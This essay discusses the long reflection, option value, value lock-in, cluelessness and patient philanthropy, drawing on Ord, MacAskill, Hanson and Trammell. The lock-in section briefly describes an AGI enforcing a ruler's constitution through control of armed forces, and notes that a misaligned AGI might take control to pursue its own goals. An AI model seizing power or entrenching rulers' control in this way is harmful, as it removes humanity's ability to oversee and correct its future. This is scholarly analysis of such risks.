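In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues for leaving choices about the far future to later generations. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He defines such a catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse, or a dystopia that nobody can end. In passages reproduced in *What is existential security*, Ord proposes that humanity first reduce this risk and keep it low, then take as long as it needs to work out what the best future would be, and only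 then start creating it. He calls the middle phase the long reflection.

Ideally, people would finish the long reflection knowing the right answer, or at least agreeing on one after thinking as well as anyone can. If they still disagreed, Ord would have them look for the best compromise. *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes his guess that this would be worth "centuries (or more)". The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested longer periods, in interviews that MichaelA collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). In one he imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he spoke of perhaps a million years. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years would be like seven hours of an 80-year life. MacAskill thinks the time would be well spent because confident people have often been badly wrong. Aristotle worked hard at ethics and still defended slavery,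 arguing that some people could not live well without it.

A reflection that long requires a very safe world. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 1% a century, humanity would have only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 years. Ord calculates that if the risk began at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe, because the risks for each century (1% + 0.9% + 0.81% and so on) add up to only 10%.

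In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill favours learning more in the meantime and taking actions that look good on many different views or leave more options open. Clean energy is one of his examples, since it limits climate change, reduces air pollution, and leaves coal in the ground for survivors who might have to rebuild industry after a collapse. Giving What We Can's *Book review* explains that he also wants a "morally exploratory world", in which people try out different political systems and argue freely about values.

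MacAskill broadened the idea in *Viatopia* (2026), written for Forethought, the research organisation where he works. A viatopia is a halfway stage from which a society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. A long reflection is only one form it could take. He rejects designing an ideal society, because past utopias tend to look dreadful to later readers. He also thinks Popper's method of fixing urgent problems one at a time is insufficient, because he expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field) to bring many huge problems at once, and people will need some way to rank them. He looks instead for things that would help a society whatever it ended up wanting, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe.

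### When leaving a choice open is worth it

The argument has four premises:

1. People today are probably wrong about some important facts and values.
2. Later people could discover these mistakes and act on what they learn.
3. Some decisions that people may soon be able to make would be irreversible.
4. Postponing those decisions would cost little compared with getting them wrong.

If all this is true, people today should avoid irreversible decisions and leave their successors able to choose. Critics mostly doubt that successors will learn and act on what they learn, that waiting has few downsides, or that waiting is possible at all. Few deny that people today hold some mistaken values.

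The value of leaving a choice open is roughly

L × A × G − W

where L is the chance that successors learn something decisive, A is the chance that they then act on it, G is the gain if they do, and W is what people lose by waiting. Suppose a world government could start settling other star systems under a plan drawn up today. Score the results out of 100, and suppose that correcting a serious flaw in the plan would be worth 40 points:

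| | Chance they learn | Chance they act | Gain | Lost by waiting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successors who are free to choose | 50% | 50% | 40 | 4 | +6 |
| Successors with little power | 50% | 10% | 40 | 4 | −2 |

With these figures, the government should wait only if the chance that successors act is above 20%. The formula also leaves out the harm successors might do with their freedom. A 15% chance that they would replace the plan with one 50 points worse would subtract 7.5 points on average, changing the +6 to −1.5.

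Ord thinks that the delay itself does very little harm. As the universe expands, the region that people could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, or 0.0002% over 10,000 years. A more serious risk is that people lose the choice during the wait, through a catastrophe or because somebody else acts first. People living during the wait may also have to make sacrifices. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's reasoning and their capacity for moral progress, and so reduce the learning that was supposed to justify a long reflection.

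### Successors who can't or won't choose well

Writers who focus on preventing extreme suffering have criticised the use of this argument as a reason to prevent extinction. The reasoning is that even if we are unsure whether humanity's future will be good, we should prevent extinction because later generations can still decide not to spread into space, or even to end civilisation. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that the inhabitants of a terrible future are unlikely to have the power or the wish to stop it. If they had both, their world would probably not have become so terrible.

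Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, whom the post quotes, explain why averages can overstate the value of leaving a decision to later people. Suppose that settling space is a mistake, and that later people are equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful people have a 90% chance of calling it off, but would do only 10 units of harm if they went ahead. Careless people have a 10% chance of calling it off, and would otherwise do 100 units of harm. The average chance of stopping is 50% and the average harm is 55 units, so multiplying the averages values the option to stop at 27.5 units. Its expected value is only 9.5 units, because people are least likely to stop when stopping would prevent the most harm.

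Lukas Gloor, also quoted in the post, argues that if people today prevent extinction and leave the prevention of suffering to their descendants, they are relying on those descendants to be wise and altruistic, and such descendants would have avoided most bad futures anyway. He expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return before compassionate people gain control. Even so, he accepts that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, because later people might discover something that changes the whole assessment.

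A reader of the post went further and doubted that even careful reflection would help, because many humans hold values the reader finds horrifying, such as a belief in harsh retribution. An option is most valuable to the person who will use it, so a pacifist has less reason to keep a choice open for a successor who admires conquest, however long that successor thinks about it.

In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview from March 2020, Ord acknowledges that people could drift down a bad path for millions of years, able to turn back at any time but never doing so. He doesn't count this as an existential catastrophe, because nothing has destroyed their potential. But in the formula, never using the option has the same effect as not having one. Ord also agreed that today's political debate falls far short of what a long reflection would need,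 and that people would have to work very hard to do better. The people who take part in a reflection may not represent everyone else. *Reading List Preview* raises the worry that they could come to see anyone who disagrees as not having thought enough.

These objections are strong against working only on survival and leaving moral questions to later people, but weaker against MacAskill's more recent proposal, which includes improving how later people will decide. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* reaches a similar conclusion, since it calls for more effort to improve the futures in which humanity survives and does not recommend increasing the risk of extinction.

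### Decisions that someone may settle this century

Leaving a choice to later people also requires that nobody makes it first. Lock-in usually means a state of affairs that later people cannot change, or can change only with great difficulty. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use a broader definition, in which a feature of the future is locked in at a certain time if people could reasonably expect many different outcomes before then and only a few afterwards. MacAskill prefers this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) because it covers rulers who could change their society but never will.

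Death has always limited how long anyone could control events, because rulers can't determine exactly what their successors will value. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, could remove this limit. In MacAskill's summary, a dominant power would train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and give it control of the armed forces and police. The power would store copies of the AGI in many places and regularly reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

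MacAskill describes other routes to a similar result. Rulers could extend their lives indefinitely, or people could design the values of the next generation. If star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled one first could keep it forever, even without a world government.

Rulers might not need this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can hold power for only 10 years but uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The arithmetic is the same as in Ord's plan for safety. If the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, their chance of lasting ten stages is only 35%. If they instead halve the risk after each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have an 81% chance of never losing power. A society that learns to make itself permanently safe may therefore also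 learn to make its government permanent.

The historical evidence for these fears is mixed. MacAskill points out that rulers have often tried to entrench their beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people, and the religion had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But Mary I burned Protestants to make England Catholic, and a few years later Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. The national constitutions that Elkins and colleagues studied lasted 17 years on average. MacAskill replies that past instability does not rule out future lock-in, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles, and that new technology could remove the causes of past upheavals. This is reasonable, but it makes the case depend on technology nobody has used in this way. The AGI would have to pursue exactly the goals its makers intended, and researchers do not yet know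 how to guarantee that. If they fail, the AI might take control to pursue its own goals, which would also end humanity's ability to choose its future.

When MacAskill published the essay in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%. He estimated that the expected variance in the value of the future would fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. For example, suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 1, with equal chances, so the variance is 0.25. It would fall by a third on average if there were a one-in-three chance that this century settled the outcome completely, or if this century were certain to move the chance of a good future to either 79% or 21%.

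People today should respond differently to these two possibilities. If there is a two-in-three chance that nothing is settled, they can reasonably try to prevent a decisive event and leave the whole choice to later generations. If the odds will shift anyway, they cannot stay neutral and have to try to improve them. MacAskill does not say which is closer to the truth, and his figure is a judgement that is not based on a model. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he describes his suggestions for what to do as potential actions that nobody has examined in depth.

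### The settlement needed to keep choices open

Robin Hanson thinks it would be dangerous for people to agree to postpone every irreversible decision for a thousand years. He attacked this kind of proposal, known as the long reflection, in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). His main reason, quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, is that ordinary local choices often add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. He argues that preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global control than preventing a nuclear war or an asteroid strike.

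Hanson and Felix Stocker have also questioned the order of Ord's phases, according to *Long reflection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bringing existential risk close to zero would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about global government, space and enhancing human minds, which are the decisions people are supposed to leave for the reflection.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill called this difficulty the lock-in paradox, because people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. The paradox remains in his description of viatopia. He wants many futures to stay possible, but also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements that keep them possible.

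In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill compares the task to the US Constitutional Convention, where the delegates fixed a process for making decisions and left room to experiment. The comparison also shows how hard it is to fix only a process. The delegates barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and made that clause impossible to amend until then. Designing a process also means deciding who can take part, and people who are left out may have no way to correct that decision.

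Hanson's objection is much weaker against a pause that covers only a few decisions. In 1959, 12 countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which froze the territorial claims of seven of them without deciding which claims were valid. The treaty has lasted more than 60 years without a world government. Antarctica is an easy case, because it is remote and there has been little money to make there. A country that gave up a lead in AI, or a company that postponed settling space, might sacrifice far more. Still, inspectors could probably monitor rocket launches or very large computing centres without controlling how everyone lives.

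A government could also close off choices by seeking wise advice. MacAskill said in 2018 that it would be reckless to tell powerful AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would have them supply arguments and, at first, leave the judgement to people. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, however, argues that people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, do not realise how bad they are, and may need a long time to correct such flaws before they build extremely powerful technology. The author accepts that the attempt may fail.

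### If nobody can foresee the effects

The philosopher Hilary Greaves raised a more basic difficulty in "Cluelessness" (2016), which is that people cannot foresee many of the distant effects of their actions. Helping a stranger across the road delays both people slightly. The delay may change when one of them conceives a child, and so which child is born, with effects that continue for centuries. Greaves does not find this kind of ignorance very troubling, because the person helping has no more reason to expect good distant effects than bad ones and can treat them as cancelling out.

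Cases are harder when people have real reasons to expect both good and bad effects but no idea how to weigh them. Bed nets, for example, save children from malaria, but they may also change birth rates, economic growth and politics in ways that could help or harm later generations. These effects do not obviously cancel out, and they may be much larger than the benefit to the children.

Leaving a choice open seems to be a case of this kind. In the earlier example, waiting was worthwhile only if successors had more than a 20% chance of acting on what they learned. If the evidence is consistent with any figure from 5% to 60%, a planner can't tell whether waiting does good or harm. Even the effects of extinction are uncertain. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals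 survived. If no species on Earth did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe at roughly 50%. If both chances are 50%, there is a 75% chance that another civilisation would replace ours. If those civilisations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction would protect only a quarter of the value it would if nothing could replace us.

MacAskill's best answer is probably to look for things that help people pursue almost any aim. Knowledge, health and the ability to avoid war seem valuable to people with very different hopes for the future. But they would also help a tyrant, so their value still depends on who uses them.

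Cluelessness is not a reason to commit now, though, because a planner who can't tell whether it is good to leave a choice open usually can't tell whether it is good to close it either. Neither option then has a long-run justification, so the planner has to decide based on effects that are easier to predict, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

### Spending now or saving for later

People who want to help later generations choose can also leave them money. The economist Philip Trammell has argued since 2020 that patient donors, who care as much about people in a hundred years as about people today, should often invest their money and let later trustees spend it. Most people prefer to have things sooner, which raises interest rates, so a donor who doesn't share that preference is paid to wait. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, a fund grows to 131 times its original size in a century.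 Its trustees may also know better by then how to use it.

Benjamin Franklin died in 1790 and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young tradesmen at 5% interest. The cities were to spend most of the money after 100 years and the rest after 200. Franklin left the final spending to the people of the cities and their state governments, "not presuming to carry my views farther". By 1990 Boston's fund held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's more than $2 million. Fewer people wanted the loans as factories replaced workshops, but the money could still do some good because Franklin had let later generations decide how to spend it. Two surviving funds are weak evidence about saving in general, though, because people rarely hear of the funds that trustees wasted or governments seized.

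Saving also makes less sense if people today have unusual influence over the future. In "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?" (2020), MacAskill measured a period's influence by how much good someone concerned with the long term could do with extra resources at that time. He argued that if civilisation might last a million centuries, people should start by giving this century about a one-in-a-million chance of being the most influential, and would need extraordinary evidence to conclude that it is. He thought the present could still be highly influential, but that influence might continue to rise as people learned more.

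Ord replied that early centuries deserve much higher starting odds, because extinction or lock-in in one of them would leave later centuries with little or nothing to influence. For example, if nothing has settled humanity's future in the roughly 2,000 centuries so far, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for events that have not yet happened gives this century about a 1-in-2,000 chance of doing so. That is still small, but it is 500 times larger than one in a million, so ordinary evidence about AI or engineered diseases could raise it to a serious level.

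MacAskill's 2025 estimate seems hard to reconcile with his earlier scepticism, though both can be true. If this century accounts for a third of the variance, at most two later centuries can account for as much, since the total can't exceed 100%. This century would then be among the three in which most is settled, out of perhaps a million. An ordinary donor could still have little power to affect the result. But a donor who accepts the newer estimate has a much stronger reason to spend soon.

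The choice between saving money and spending it now is sensitive to small changes in the figures. Suppose a fund earns 5% a year, there is a 2% chance each year that its trustees lose or misuse everything, and the cost of doing a given amount of good rises by 2% a year. After a century, each dollar saved will do 2.4 times as much good on average as a dollar spent now. If there is also a one-in-three chance that the opportunity will be gone by then, the figure falls to 1.6. But if the yearly chance of losing the fund is 3%, saving does less good on average than spending now, even if the opportunity is sure to last.

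Saving money for later also can't make up for lost time. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, published by AI Impacts in September 2019, Hanson said it was too early to put much effort into the risks of AI, because people would know more later and could use the resources elsewhere until then. In his 80,000 Hours interview six months later, Ord agreed that some work might achieve more once people could see what form AI would take. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament then underestimated how fast AI would advance. Donors who had waited could still pay researchers, but training a new researcher takes years, so a donor who starts when the danger is obvious may find too few people to hire.
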